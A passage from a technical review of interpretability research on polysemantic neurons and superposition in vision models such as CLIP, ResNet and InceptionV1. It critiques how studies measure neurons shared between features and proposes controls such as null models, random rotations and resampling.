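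Neuron 563 may therefore be slightly more meaningful than a random direction in its layer, but most of what the study reports about individual outputs might also hold for random directions. Aravindan and colleagues could check this by randomly rotating the 1,024 outputs of each layer and running their procedure again. If as many rotated units have low entropy and preferences like those of neuron 563, those preferences are weak evidence of how the network uses its neurons.

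### Whether the image encoder loses the bindings

The misclassification rate doesn't measure binding either. An embedding can be closer to the square centroid than to the circle centroid without containing any information about which object is red. A test of binding needs pairs of images with the same features in different combinations, such as a red circle beside a blue square and a blue circle beside a red square.

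Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, ran such a test on computer-generated scenes with two objects. They trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict its colour from CLIP's image embedding. On combinations absent from the training set, the classifiers were right 96% of the time. Random guessing would give 12%. A better comparison is the 66% that the same kind of classifier reached using an encoder trained to recognise all the attributes without linking them to objects.

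CLIP did much worse when it had to choose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped. It was right 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Applying one learned linear transformation to the text embeddings raised its accuracy to 95%, with the image encoder unchanged. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the image embeddings contain the bindings and that the problem is how CLIP matches images with text. This offers another explanation for the Grad-CAM maps, since they depend on the match between image and prompt.

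This is strong evidence that shared neurons don't destroy the bindings inside the image encoder when a scene has two objects, but the evidence is weaker for crowded scenes. As the number of objects grew, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for image embeddings but stayed above 80% for text. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that objects in images are harder to keep apart because their pixels overlap, but interference between features would also get worse as more features appear together. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) found that models trained on enough data can bind features correctly even in new combinations, so how well a model binds features depends partly on its training.

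### A rerun that would settle the question

What Aravindan and colleagues do show is that some MLP outputs in CLIP strongly prefer certain shapes and colours, and that at least one prefers two shapes over a third when a single object is present. Whether features that share more neurons are also harder to bind is still open. A new experiment could answer this with the same kind of images:

1. Draw 20 shapes in 6 colours and 5 positions, one object per image, at 5 sizes. This gives 3,000 images in which every combination is equally common.
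2. Record all 98,304 inner units after the activation function. Record the 24,576 outputs as well, both as they are and after a random rotation.
3. Put a neuron in a shape's responsive set if its average activation for that shape is high, using the mean rule with a fixed percentile. Count the neurons that each pair of shapes shares, and compare the count with chance overlap.
4. Draw scenes with two or more objects and train linear classifiers to read each shape's colour from the image embedding. For each pair of shapes, count how often the classifier gives one shape the other's colour.
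5. Test whether pairs that share more neurons also have more colour swaps.

The first step uses 20 shapes because they form 190 pairs, whereas five shapes form only ten, too few to detect a weak correlation. Because the single-object images are balanced, a preference for red can't make a neuron appear to prefer circles. A researcher can also use these images to test whether a neuron adds up its features or detects a combination, by comparing its activation for red circles with its activations for red squares and blue circles.

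The 190 pairs aren't independent, since each shape belongs to 19 of them. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, the researcher should repeatedly shuffle the names of the 20 shapes in the table of shared neurons, leaving the table of colour swaps alone and recalculating the correlation each time. The researcher would also need to subtract each shape's average from both tables. Otherwise a shape that is hard to recognise could create the same kind of false link as the common features did in S.

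If shared inner units still predict colour swaps after these corrections, this will be the first direct support for the superposition hypothesis in CLIP, though researchers would have to switch off the shared units to show that they cause the errors. If the shared units don't predict the swaps, and the classifiers identify the colours accurately while CLIP still chooses the wrong captions, the better explanation is how CLIP matches images with text.

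## What has been observed in networks trained on natural images

Several literature searches found no study that runs the whole procedure on photographs, from top-activating crops to responsive sets to a count of shared neurons. The closest match is the experiment by Aravindan and colleagues on drawn shapes. Nobody seems to have published a Jaccard index, or an overlap compared with chance, for a pair of features in photographs such as dog fur and car wheels.

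Researchers have published parts of the procedure, however. Two studies start with a list of concepts and look for the neurons that correspond to each. A larger number of studies start with single neurons and examine whether each neuron's top images show one thing or several. All of these studies except a survey of 835 models use convolutional networks, where a neuron is one channel.

### Birds and cars in VGG-19

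Among methods that start from features, the HINT method of Wang and colleagues comes closest to measuring feature overlap between neurons, because it lists the neurons for each concept and a neuron can appear on several lists. The concepts are the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the broader categories above them in WordNet, a database of word meanings. A husky therefore also counts as a canine, a mammal and an animal, although the network was trained only on the narrow labels.

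HINT finds the regions for "bird" by keeping the positions on the layer's activation maps that affect the network's bird score at least half as much as the strongest position. It trains a linear classifier on these regions and scores each neuron by how much the classifier's output changes when the neuron keeps its real values instead of random ones. The 10 highest-scoring neurons form the list.

In one of the last convolutional layers of VGG-19, neuron 445 contributes most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributes to "canine". This overlap is expected because every canine belongs to the other four categories. Neurons 322 and 347 are on the lists for both "reptile" and "bird", which Wang and colleagues attribute to similar body shapes. Oddly, neuron 199 is on the lists for "mammal", "bird" and "car".

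One shared neuron is weak evidence of a link between birds and cars, because two random sets of 10 from the layer's 512 neurons would share at least one about 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues discuss eleven concepts for this layer, which form 55 pairs, so about ten pairs would share a neuron even if all the lists were random. Neuron 199 may also be one of the general neurons that inflate the overlap of many pairs.

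Another weakness of the score is that it uses the size of the change in the classifier's output but ignores its direction. A neuron that activates on birds but not on cars could therefore appear on the list for "car", because its activity helps the classifier rule cars out.

The bird classifier's response to car wheels is better evidence, since it can happen only if wheels activate neurons that count towards "bird". Wang and colleagues show this response in example images but don't report how often it occurs.

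They also tested how many neurons a concept needs. They trained classifiers for "animal" on different fractions of a layer's neurons, taking the highest-scoring neurons first, and used the classifiers to locate birds in photographs. The table gives the percentage of birds the classifiers located correctly.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | Using 10% of neurons | Using 80% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
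| VGG-16 | 512 | 66.6% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1,024 | 60.2% | 80.2% |
| Inception v3 | 768 | 49.0% | 56.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that few neurons in VGG-16 but most in ResNet-50 are responsible for "animal". The VGG-16 figures show only that 51 neurons are enough to locate the birds, and hundreds more might respond to them. Even so, a list of 10 neurons may contain most of what VGG-16 needs for a concept but only a small part of what ResNet-50 needs, so the same number of shared neurons would mean different things in the two networks.

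### Fifteen neurons for "pool table"

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) examined all 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. Much as Bau and colleagues did, they gave each neuron whichever of 1,105 labels best matched the positions of its top 0.5% of activations. They measured the match with a Jaccard index calculated on pixels instead of neurons.

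Many neurons shared a label. "Pool table" was the best match for 15 neurons, "house" for 12, "corridor" for 11, and "cockpit" and "bed" for 10 each. Labels had 2.61 neurons on average, and 42% of them had only one. This implies about 196 labels, of which about 82 belong to a single neuron. The other 430 neurons, or 84% of the layer, share their label with at least one other neuron.

These numbers count neurons per feature, which is the reverse of what an overlap score measures. They can't be used to calculate overlap because each neuron has only one label. But they suggest that the layer doesn't store each feature in as few neurons as possible, since a layer badly short of neurons would be unlikely to use 15 for pool tables.

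The 15 neurons may not all do the same thing, though. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes two VGG-16 neurons that both respond to cats, one to the faces and fur of house cats and the other to close-ups and faces of tabbies. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish. The two kinds of stripes are similar in meaning, but a network that has to tell the animals apart may use them very differently.

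Mu and Andreas combined up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT to describe the neurons more precisely. This raised the average match from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still low. With up to three concepts per formula, 97% of the labels were unique, and with up to ten, all of them were. Mu and Andreas interpreted this as specialisation among the neurons. But there are so many possible formulas that even near-duplicate neurons get different ones. For example, "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as two labels.

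The formulas could be used to put a neuron into several responsive sets, but the result would depend heavily on the labels. For example, neuron 106's best single label is "bullring", while its longer formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields. If it were put in all eight sets, 28 pairs of features would share it, although the single feature "sports ground" describes it well enough.

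Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random neurons by hand and judged that 31% of them, about 40, responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Another 28 had formulas that looked just as mixed, but the concepts in each formula shared a visual pattern. For example, the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for.

Of roughly 68 neurons whose labels looked unrelated, about two in five each responded to a single pattern. Measuring overlap from the labels alone would have counted all 68 as shared between unrelated features. The inspection was subjective, but this is the best available estimate of how much missing labels can exaggerate overlap.

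### How alike a neuron's top images are

A study that starts from neurons doesn't need a list of features. The simplest approach is to measure how similar a neuron's top-activating images are to each other. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) averaged the similarity over all pairs of a neuron's five top images. Their main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares two images by the activations they produce in another vision network.

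Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against an earlier experiment with human participants. Each participant saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images would activate it strongly. LPIPS predicted these choices fairly well for early layers of ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, so they used it mainly on an early layer with 256 neurons, in a ResNet-50 trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

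A second feature usually lowers the score. If a neuron's five top images show three cats and two cars, only 4 of the 10 pairs match. But five images can easily miss a second feature. One that accounts for a fifth of a neuron's strong activations will be absent from all five about a third of the time. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron has more than one feature, since a neuron for a single abstract feature, such as an elliptical shape, may have top images that look nothing alike.

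Klindt and colleagues then searched for other directions in the layer by grouping images with similar activations. Top images for the same direction resembled each other more than top images for the same neuron did. The result was about the same with 128, 256 and 512 directions in this 256-dimensional layer.

This fits superposition but doesn't establish it. Nobody checked whether a decoder could recover 512 separate features, and some of the directions may be near-copies of others. Some directions would also be clearer than the neurons if the features lay on orthogonal directions rotated from the neuron axes, a case Shi and colleagues distinguish from superposition. The comparison also favours the new directions somewhat, because the method selects them for grouping similar images.

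In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the participants' task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their Machine Interpretability Score is the estimated probability of choosing the right image, averaged over 20 tasks per neuron. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure adjusted to match human judgements. For individual neurons, the score correlated with human results at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows.

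They also tested the score on neurons that people hadn't yet rated. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, participants found the high-scoring neurons easier than randomly chosen ones and the low-scoring neurons harder. This result supports using the score in place of the human task.

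Zimmermann and colleagues applied this measure to more than 70 million neurons and other units in 835 vision models. Average scores per model ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, and models that classified images more accurately tended to score lower. GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) had the highest average, so the cat-and-car neuron and many other early examples come from a network whose neurons are unusually easy to predict.

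However, the score can't be converted into a number of features per neuron. Suppose two cat images have a similarity of 0.6, and a cat image has a similarity of 0.2 to anything else. A new cat image then has an average similarity of 0.6 to the top images of a neuron that responds only to cats, and 0.4 to those of a neuron that responds equally to cats and cars. Both values are well above its similarity of 0.2 to the weakly activating images, so the right choice is clear for both neurons, and a polysemantic neuron can still score well.

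### Whether the top images form separate groups

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, looked directly for groups among each neuron's top-activating patches. They ran an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and collected the 50 patches that activated each neuron most. They used CLIP's image encoder to convert each patch into 512 numbers, then used k-means clustering to sort these encodings into two to five groups.

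The Polysemanticity Index multiplies three components, each compared with 20 random versions of the data.

| Component | What it measures | Random version |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | How much closer patches are to their own group than to the nearest other group | The patches' lists of numbers after a random rotation |
| Class agreement | How well the groups match the photographs' class labels | Shuffled group labels |
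| Nameability | How far the best of 1,602 text descriptions of a group is ahead of the second best | Shuffled or unrelated descriptions |

Each component is rescaled so that 0.5 means no better than random and 1 is the maximum. A neuron that scores 0.5 on all three therefore has an index of 0.125. Neuron 1680 in the last stage of the network has a high index, with 54% of its patches in one group and 46% in another. One group shows vertical, column-like shapes and the other shows foliage. Neuron 1721 responds consistently to dog faces and has a lower index.

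Gupta and Kumar report that the index clearly separates the 2,048 neurons in the last stage from random data. Their table gives an AUC of 0.987, but the text gives 0.599, which would be only slightly better than guessing. They also find higher values in the last stage than in the one before it, and conclude that neurons become more polysemantic with depth.

These results are doubtful. Rotating a set of points preserves the distances between them, so the rotated set should have the same separation as the original, apart from small differences caused by k-means initialization. Every neuron should then score about 0.5 on this component. According to the table, however, separation alone distinguishes real neurons from random data perfectly, which the comparison as described can't produce.

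The patches may also form groups simply because some come from the same photograph. The method doesn't limit each photograph to one patch, so almost identical patches from a few photographs could form tight groups with matching class labels.

The rankings are unstable too. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.42, even though those 40 should all have been among the 50. Switching to another text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 for the nameability component. The index might still pick out some polysemantic neurons, but with correlations this low, it is a poor guide to which are the most polysemantic.

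A simpler explanation for the difference between layers is that two of the index's three components are higher for groups that match object classes or have a clear name, and features in later layers correspond more closely to whole objects. The index would therefore rise with depth even if the number of features per neuron stayed the same.

### Grouping images by what drives the neuron

Two images can activate a neuron for different reasons even if they look alike, so *PURE* groups a neuron's top 100 images by how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its activation. The contribution is the earlier neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the later one. For example, neuron 2 in one network responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, and different neurons in the previous layer contribute to its activation in each case.

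*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) groups a neuron's top-activating images by the activations of all the neurons in the same layer. These activations reflect everything in the picture, including things unrelated to that neuron. *PURE* produced more distinct groups than this older method when the similarity of the resulting crops was measured with CLIP. This held for ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and for two to five groups per neuron.

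In ResNet-50, the top-activating examples separated clearly into two groups for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in the layer before the classifier. One neuron responds to lipstick and boars, another to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Some neurons respond to one feature, such as lines or coral, and neuron 1177 seems to respond to three. The count is approximate because *PURE* gives no cut-off for a clear separation, and k-means reduces the distances within groups even when there are no real groups.

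A few hundred neurons would be roughly 10% to 20% of the layer, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found by hand in a smaller network. However, a footnote in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* cites several studies as evidence that polysemantic neurons are rare in ImageNet models.

Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. In Inception V3, the older method splits one neuron's images into underwater scenes and scuba divers, which a strict observer would count as one feature and another observer as two. Every method based on top-activating images also misses weaker second features. A substantial minority of neurons seem to have two or more strong features, but a more exact figure does not seem justified.

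### What the interventions add

All the evidence described so far comes from observing how neurons respond to existing photographs. Several of these studies also changed the images or the network, which can rule out explanations that observation alone cannot.

Gupta and Kumar took ten neurons with a high index and replaced the patch where each neuron was most active with other patches. A different patch from the same group raised the activation by 0.15 of the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other group lowered it, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron. Putting a patch from the same group elsewhere in the image left the activation at the original position almost unchanged.

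They take this as proof that the groups cause the activation. That is reasonable for the patch's own group, but the result for the other group is harder to explain. If a neuron responds to both columns and foliage, swapping one for the other should keep it active. The drop suggests either that the neuron's activation also depends on the surroundings, or that one group shows something that only appeared alongside the real cause. Pasting patches from both groups onto the same plain background would help distinguish these explanations.

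Hesse and colleagues changed the network instead. They replaced the ResNet-50 neuron for digital clocks and cauliflowers with three neurons, by copying its incoming connections and deleting some of them:

- The clock neuron keeps every connection except those that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
- The cauliflower neuron keeps every connection except those that matter mainly for clocks.
- The remainder neuron keeps only the connections that aren't specific to either.

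The clock and cauliflower neurons both contain the non-specific connections, so adding the two neurons together would count those connections twice. Subtracting the remainder neuron corrects this and gives exactly the original activation, so the network's output doesn't change.

On new images, the clock neuron closely followed the original neuron for clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the cauliflower neuron did the opposite. Hesse and colleagues repeated this for every neuron in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic. On average, the neuron for the class in the image had 114% or 125% of the original activation, depending on the class, and the neuron for the other class had −9% or −21%. The remainder was close to zero.

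The deletion result is evidence that clocks and cauliflowers don't share a hidden pattern, such as bright patches on a dark background, which crops alone can't rule out. If the neuron were responding to such a pattern, deleting the connections for cauliflowers should also have weakened its response to clocks. However, Hesse and colleagues chose how many connections to delete by maximising the separation on training images, and they didn't try the same edit on a control neuron with one feature, such as fur shared by two breeds of dog. If the edit could separate the breeds as well, then separating clocks from cauliflowers would be little evidence that a neuron is polysemantic.

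The same doubt applies more strongly to *Subnetworks and Superposition*, a student project on AlexNet by Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan. They took a neuron that responded to both dogs and stripes, and trained a mask that kept only 3% to 7% of the weights and made the neuron respond only to dogs. The neuron's activations for dogs and stripes overlapped before masking and separated afterwards. But the mask sometimes changed the neuron's response to other images considerably, and a mask trained to separate two groups of images may succeed even if the original neuron responded to both in the same way.

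None of these experiments shows whether a shared neuron affects the network's predictions. Mu and Andreas come closest to testing this. They found a neuron that contributes to the prediction "clean room" and also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

This looks like interference in a real network. The method didn't work consistently on other networks trained for the same task, so it probably depends on something specific to this one. But pasting in an igloo changes the activations of many neurons, so the shared neuron may not be what changes the answer. One test would be to switch off that neuron while the igloo is in the picture and see whether the answer returns to "corridor".

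### From single neurons to pairs of features

The studies of single neurons can't show which features share many neurons. The few hundred neurons that *PURE* separates could respond to hundreds of different pairs of features, or they could all respond to the same few pairs.

Knowing how many neurons each feature has as well doesn't help. The table shows two imaginary layers, with four neurons each, in which every neuron responds to two features and every feature has two neurons.

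| Neuron | Features in layer X | Features in layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fur, wheels | fur, wheels |
| 2 | fur, wheels | wheels, grass |
| 3 | grass, sky | grass, sky |
| 4 | grass, sky | sky, fur |

In layer X, fur and wheels activate the same two neurons, so their Jaccard index is 1. In layer Y, they share one neuron out of three, so the index is 1/3. If each neuron responds equally to both of its features, the next layer can't distinguish fur from wheels in layer X. In layer Y, each feature activates a different pair of neurons, so the next layer can identify any feature that appears alone. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would find four polysemantic neurons in each layer and miss this difference.

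The work of Hesse and colleagues could fill part of the gap with little extra effort. Comparing their lists of relevant neurons for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would give an overlap for all 499,500 pairs of classes, which could then be tested against a null model that keeps each neuron's number of classes fixed. This would measure effects on class scores instead of responses to features such as fur, but it would cover all 1,000 classes, none of which were chosen for sharing neurons. The examples in *PURE* would be poorly suited to this calculation, because lipstick and boars were noticed as a pair only because one neuron responds to both.

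## How the choice of features changes the result

Two studies of the same layer can report different overlaps simply because they chose their features differently. Researchers notice some pairs of features, such as lipstick and boars in ResNet-50, only because one neuron responds to both, while two features picked from a list of words might share no neurons. Researchers can take features from the crops of individual neurons, a list of labels, or the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and each source biases the result differently.

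### Features read off the neurons' crops

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and each feature activates a random 20 of them. Two features chosen without looking at any neuron share 20 · 20 / 512 = 0.78 neurons on average. Now suppose a researcher browses the crops, finds a neuron that responds to two features and picks that pair. The features certainly share this neuron, and each has 19 others among the remaining 511, so the expected overlap is

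1 + 19 · 19 / 511 = 1.71

The overlap more than doubles, although these two features are no more closely related than any others in the layer. With random sets, the increase is at most about one neuron, so it matters most when the sets are small. The expected overlap rises from 0.02 to 1.01 with 3 neurons per feature, but only from 19.5 to 20.2 with 100.

The increase can be much larger in a real network, where a few pairs may share many neurons and most share none. If a researcher lists every pair of features found on every neuron, a pair that shares 16 neurons appears on the list 16 times. The expected overlap of a pair picked at random from this list is

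mean + variance / mean

where the mean and variance are those of the overlap over all pairs. For the random layer, this again gives 1.71. But if 95% of pairs shared nothing and the other 5% shared 16 neurons each, the mean would be 0.80, close to that of the random layer, and every pair on the list would share 16 neurons.

Choosing features that have a clean neuron, one whose crops show nothing else, lowers the measured overlap. The effect is small in the random layer, where the expected overlap falls from 0.78 to 19 · 19 / 510 = 0.71 if each of two features has one clean neuron. In a trained network, however, features with clean neurons may be unusual, as they were in the toy models when features were rare. A list of such features could therefore consist mostly of features that share few neurons. Ranking neurons by entropy, as in the CLIP experiment, adds a different bias because it favours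 neurons tuned to combinations.

A researcher who finds a pair of features on one neuron can easily correct for this by leaving that neuron out and comparing the remaining overlap with the 0.71 expected by chance. This tests whether two features that share one neuron also share others. The test would be useful for the cats and cars in layer 4e of InceptionV1.

### Features from a list of labels

If the features come from a list of labels, their choice doesn't depend on the neurons, but some of them may be very similar. For example, a list of 20 features that includes five breeds of dog has 190 pairs, 10 of which are pairs of breeds. If each pair of breeds shares 12 of its 20 neurons and the other pairs share 0.78 on average, as chance predicts, the mean for the whole list is 1.37, about 75% above chance.

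Similarity between classes may also explain a high overlap in a language model. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) selected the 30% of GPT-2's neurons (here, values in a layer's output) that were most active for each class of text. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, which they interpret as a high degree of polysemanticity. But two random sets of that size would share about 30% of their neurons, and neurons that respond to film reviews in general would be in both sets.

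Features that often appear together, such as fur and grass, can seem to share neurons under the mean rule as well as the share rule. Suppose 4% of the crops in a dataset show road, 2.5% show wheels and 2% show both. Thirty neurons respond only to road and 30 others only to wheels, with an activation of 1 when their feature is present and 0 otherwise. Under the mean rule with the 95th percentile, the cut-off for a road neuron is 0, because the neuron is inactive on 96% of the crops. Its average over the wheel crops is 0.8, since 80% of them also show road, so the set for wheels includes it. The set for road likewise includes the wheel neurons, which have an average of 0.5 over the road crops. Both sets contain the same 60 neurons, so the Jaccard index is 1 instead of 0.

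Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in real networks in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. They calculated concept activation vectors, which point from the activations of images without a concept to those of images with it, for 40 attributes of celebrity faces in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In their version, a neuron's entry is proportional to the difference between its average activations on the two groups of images, so the method uses much the same information as the mean rule. Attributes that often appear together, such as beard and necktie, had similar directions, while those that rarely do, such as moustache and makeup, had opposite ones. Patterns of co-occurrence can therefore lower a measured overlap as well as raise it.

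Erogullari and colleagues then adjusted the directions until they were almost orthogonal, and the new directions separated images with and without each attribute about as well as the original ones. Detecting a beard therefore doesn't require a direction similar to the one for neckties. However, a layer of 512 neurons can easily contain 40 orthogonal directions, so this doesn't show that the networks themselves represent the two attributes separately.

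The sharing may also be real. In one experiment, Prieto and colleagues compressed 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, so that each occurred most often with its neighbours. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features' directions in the same ring, so features that often occurred together had similar directions. With 6 to 10 dimensions it formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 it stored all the features at right angles to one another.

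As with fur and grass, crops that show only one of the two features can distinguish real sharing from an artefact. In the example, 0.5% of crops show wheels without road, which is still 250 crops in a dataset of 50,000.

If there are too few such crops, a regression can help. *ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that methods that analyse one concept at a time count the variance shared by two correlated concepts towards both. Predicting a neuron's activation from both labels together avoids this. In the example, a road neuron gets a weight of 1 for road and 0 for wheels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) uses this approach to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. The method favours short descriptions, so it may keep only one of two similar breeds even when the neuron responds to both.

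How common the features are also affects the result. Under the share rule, common features tend to have larger responsive sets, which raises the raw count. Dividing by chance overlap corrects for this, but not for features missing from the list. People label things they often name and photograph, and the toy models suggest that rare features are more likely to share neurons, so a list of common objects could underestimate sharing.

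### Features from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE finds features without labels. It approximates the activations x at one position by a sum:

x ≈ b + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + …

Here b is a constant, d(i) is the direction of feature i, with one weight per neuron, and f(i) is the feature's strength, which is usually zero. A researcher can put a neuron in a feature's responsive set if the neuron's weight in d(i) is large.

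Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of that network. Some of the resulting features clearly share a neuron. For example, neuron 376 in layer 3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE seems to split it into two similar features, a detector for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries at the same angle.

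The number of features on a neuron also depends on how the SAE was trained. Neuron 359 in the same layer responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. With three features, three pairs of features share neuron 359. If the third disappeared, only one pair would share it, even though InceptionV1 had not changed.

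A larger dictionary can also split one feature into several near-duplicates, as Bricken and colleagues observed in a small language model. Suppose a dictionary has 20 unrelated features with 20 random neurons each, and a larger one splits each feature into three versions, any two of which share 16 neurons. The larger dictionary has 60 features, and 60 of its 1,770 pairs are near-duplicates. The mean overlap rises from 0.78 to 1.30 shared neurons per pair.

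This effect on the mean almost disappears in a large dictionary. If 1,000 features split into three versions each, near-duplicates make up only 3,000 of about 4.5 million pairs, and the mean rises to 0.79. But those 3,000 pairs would fill the top of any ranking by overlap, so a researcher who looked only at the highest scores would see only near-duplicates.

Gorton's SAEs for layers 3a and 3b also covered only part of each layer. InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and in layer 3b the SAE used only the branch with 5-by-5 filters, which has 96 of the 480 neurons. Two random sets of 10 neurons share 1.04 neurons on average if drawn from this branch, but 0.21 if drawn from the whole layer. When Gorton later trained an SAE on the whole layer, even the most specialised feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch. An SAE trained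 on one branch therefore leaves out some of the neurons that belong in the sets.

### What lies below the top crops

To examine a feature, Gorton divided the range from zero to its highest activation into ten equal intervals and took random images from each, rather than looking only at the images that activated it most. She did this because of the interpretability illusion, in which a neuron's top examples suggest one simple meaning but other examples contradict it.

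The term "interpretability illusion" comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a language model, and their neurons are the 768 values of its final layer at one position. For each neuron, they collected the ten sentences with the highest activation in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and several from novels were about people taking out objects such as a business card. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

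A feature list based on one collection would miss most of these patterns, and combining the collections might not help. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from two collections and found that the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, one collection's top ten were all higher than the other's, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from that collection.

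Gorton's intervals can reveal features that appear at lower activations, but only if the dataset contains them. All her images came from ImageNet, which InceptionV1 was trained on. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets.

Researchers have since found that lower activations matter in vision models too. Oikarinen and Weng switched off each neuron in ResNet-50 and measured how much the accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. The 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for an average of only 1.5% of its total effect, though this is over seven times their share of the images. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a count based on top crops would put it in the set for snow only. The neuron might respond to both because sled dogs appear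 in snow.

The estimated share of polysemantic neurons also depends on the range of activations examined. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations in a ResNet-18 into five ranges and found the best labels for each. Neuron 368, for example, had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They judged that about 85% of 128 randomly chosen neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in the full range, whereas Mu and Andreas had found 31% at the highest activations.

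The 85% may be too high. In untrained networks, the method gave labels such as "black or blue or grey" to every range, so these labels don't indicate a learned feature. In the trained network, they appeared in the lowest range for 93% of neurons and in the second lowest for 37%, but almost never in the other three. If the inspection included these labels, many neurons would have been counted as responding to unrelated concepts. La Rosa and colleagues also call the judgement subjective.

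Unrelated images at lower activations don't always indicate a second feature. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports that descriptions of neurons matched the top 0.1% of images well, while the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things, partly because the dataset contains few images of each object. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 images per class. Even if all 50 images of one class activated a neuron most strongly, 450 of the 500 images in its top 1% would show something else. A second feature should therefore count only if it is more common in an activation interval than in the whole dataset.

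### Checks that a study can run

Resampling the features tests whether a few of them produce the result. The researcher draws 50 features at random, with replacement, from a list of 50, recalculates the mean overlap, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If a feature is drawn twice, the researcher has to leave out the pair it forms with itself, because a feature always overlaps completely with itself. The researcher should resample features rather than pairs, because pairs that share a feature aren't independent. If the mean stays well above chance in nearly every resample, a handful of features can't be responsible for the result. But resampling can't correct a bias that affects the whole list, so it is worth repeating the measurement with features from another source, such as a sparse autoencoder.

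Matching pairs of features on visual similarity and co-occurrence can rule out both as explanations for overlap. Researchers can measure similarity by comparing the features' crops with DreamSim or by asking people to rate them. The similarity scores shouldn't come from the network under study, because shared neurons would raise them. To measure co-occurrence, researchers divide the fraction of crops that show both features by the fraction expected if the features were independent. Wheels and road in the earlier example have a ratio of 0.02 / (0.04 · 0.025) = 20.

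To test for sharing between unrelated features, the researcher keeps only pairs with low similarity and a ratio near 1. If these pairs still share more neurons than a suitable null model predicts, neither resemblance nor shared photographs can easily explain the excess. A study of wheels and road would instead compare that pair with others with a similar ratio.

Splitting the images in half guards against coincidences in the crops, because the researcher chooses the features and pairs on one half and measures their overlap on the other. Oikarinen and Weng similarly fit their explanations to 70% of the images and test them on a separate 20%. But if the researcher chose a pair because one neuron responds to both features, that neuron will respond to both in the second half as well, so the researcher has to leave it out of the count. Using two different datasets instead of random halves also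 tests whether the result depends on one dataset.

Varying the number of top crops, k, and the membership threshold tests whether the result depends on an arbitrary cut-off. It may, because high activations are rare, so many of the selected images lie just above the cut-off. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. In their toy calculation, however, a small step changed the selection by only 2% to 3%, compared with 1% to 2% for their proposed method. The instability in a real layer still has to be measured.

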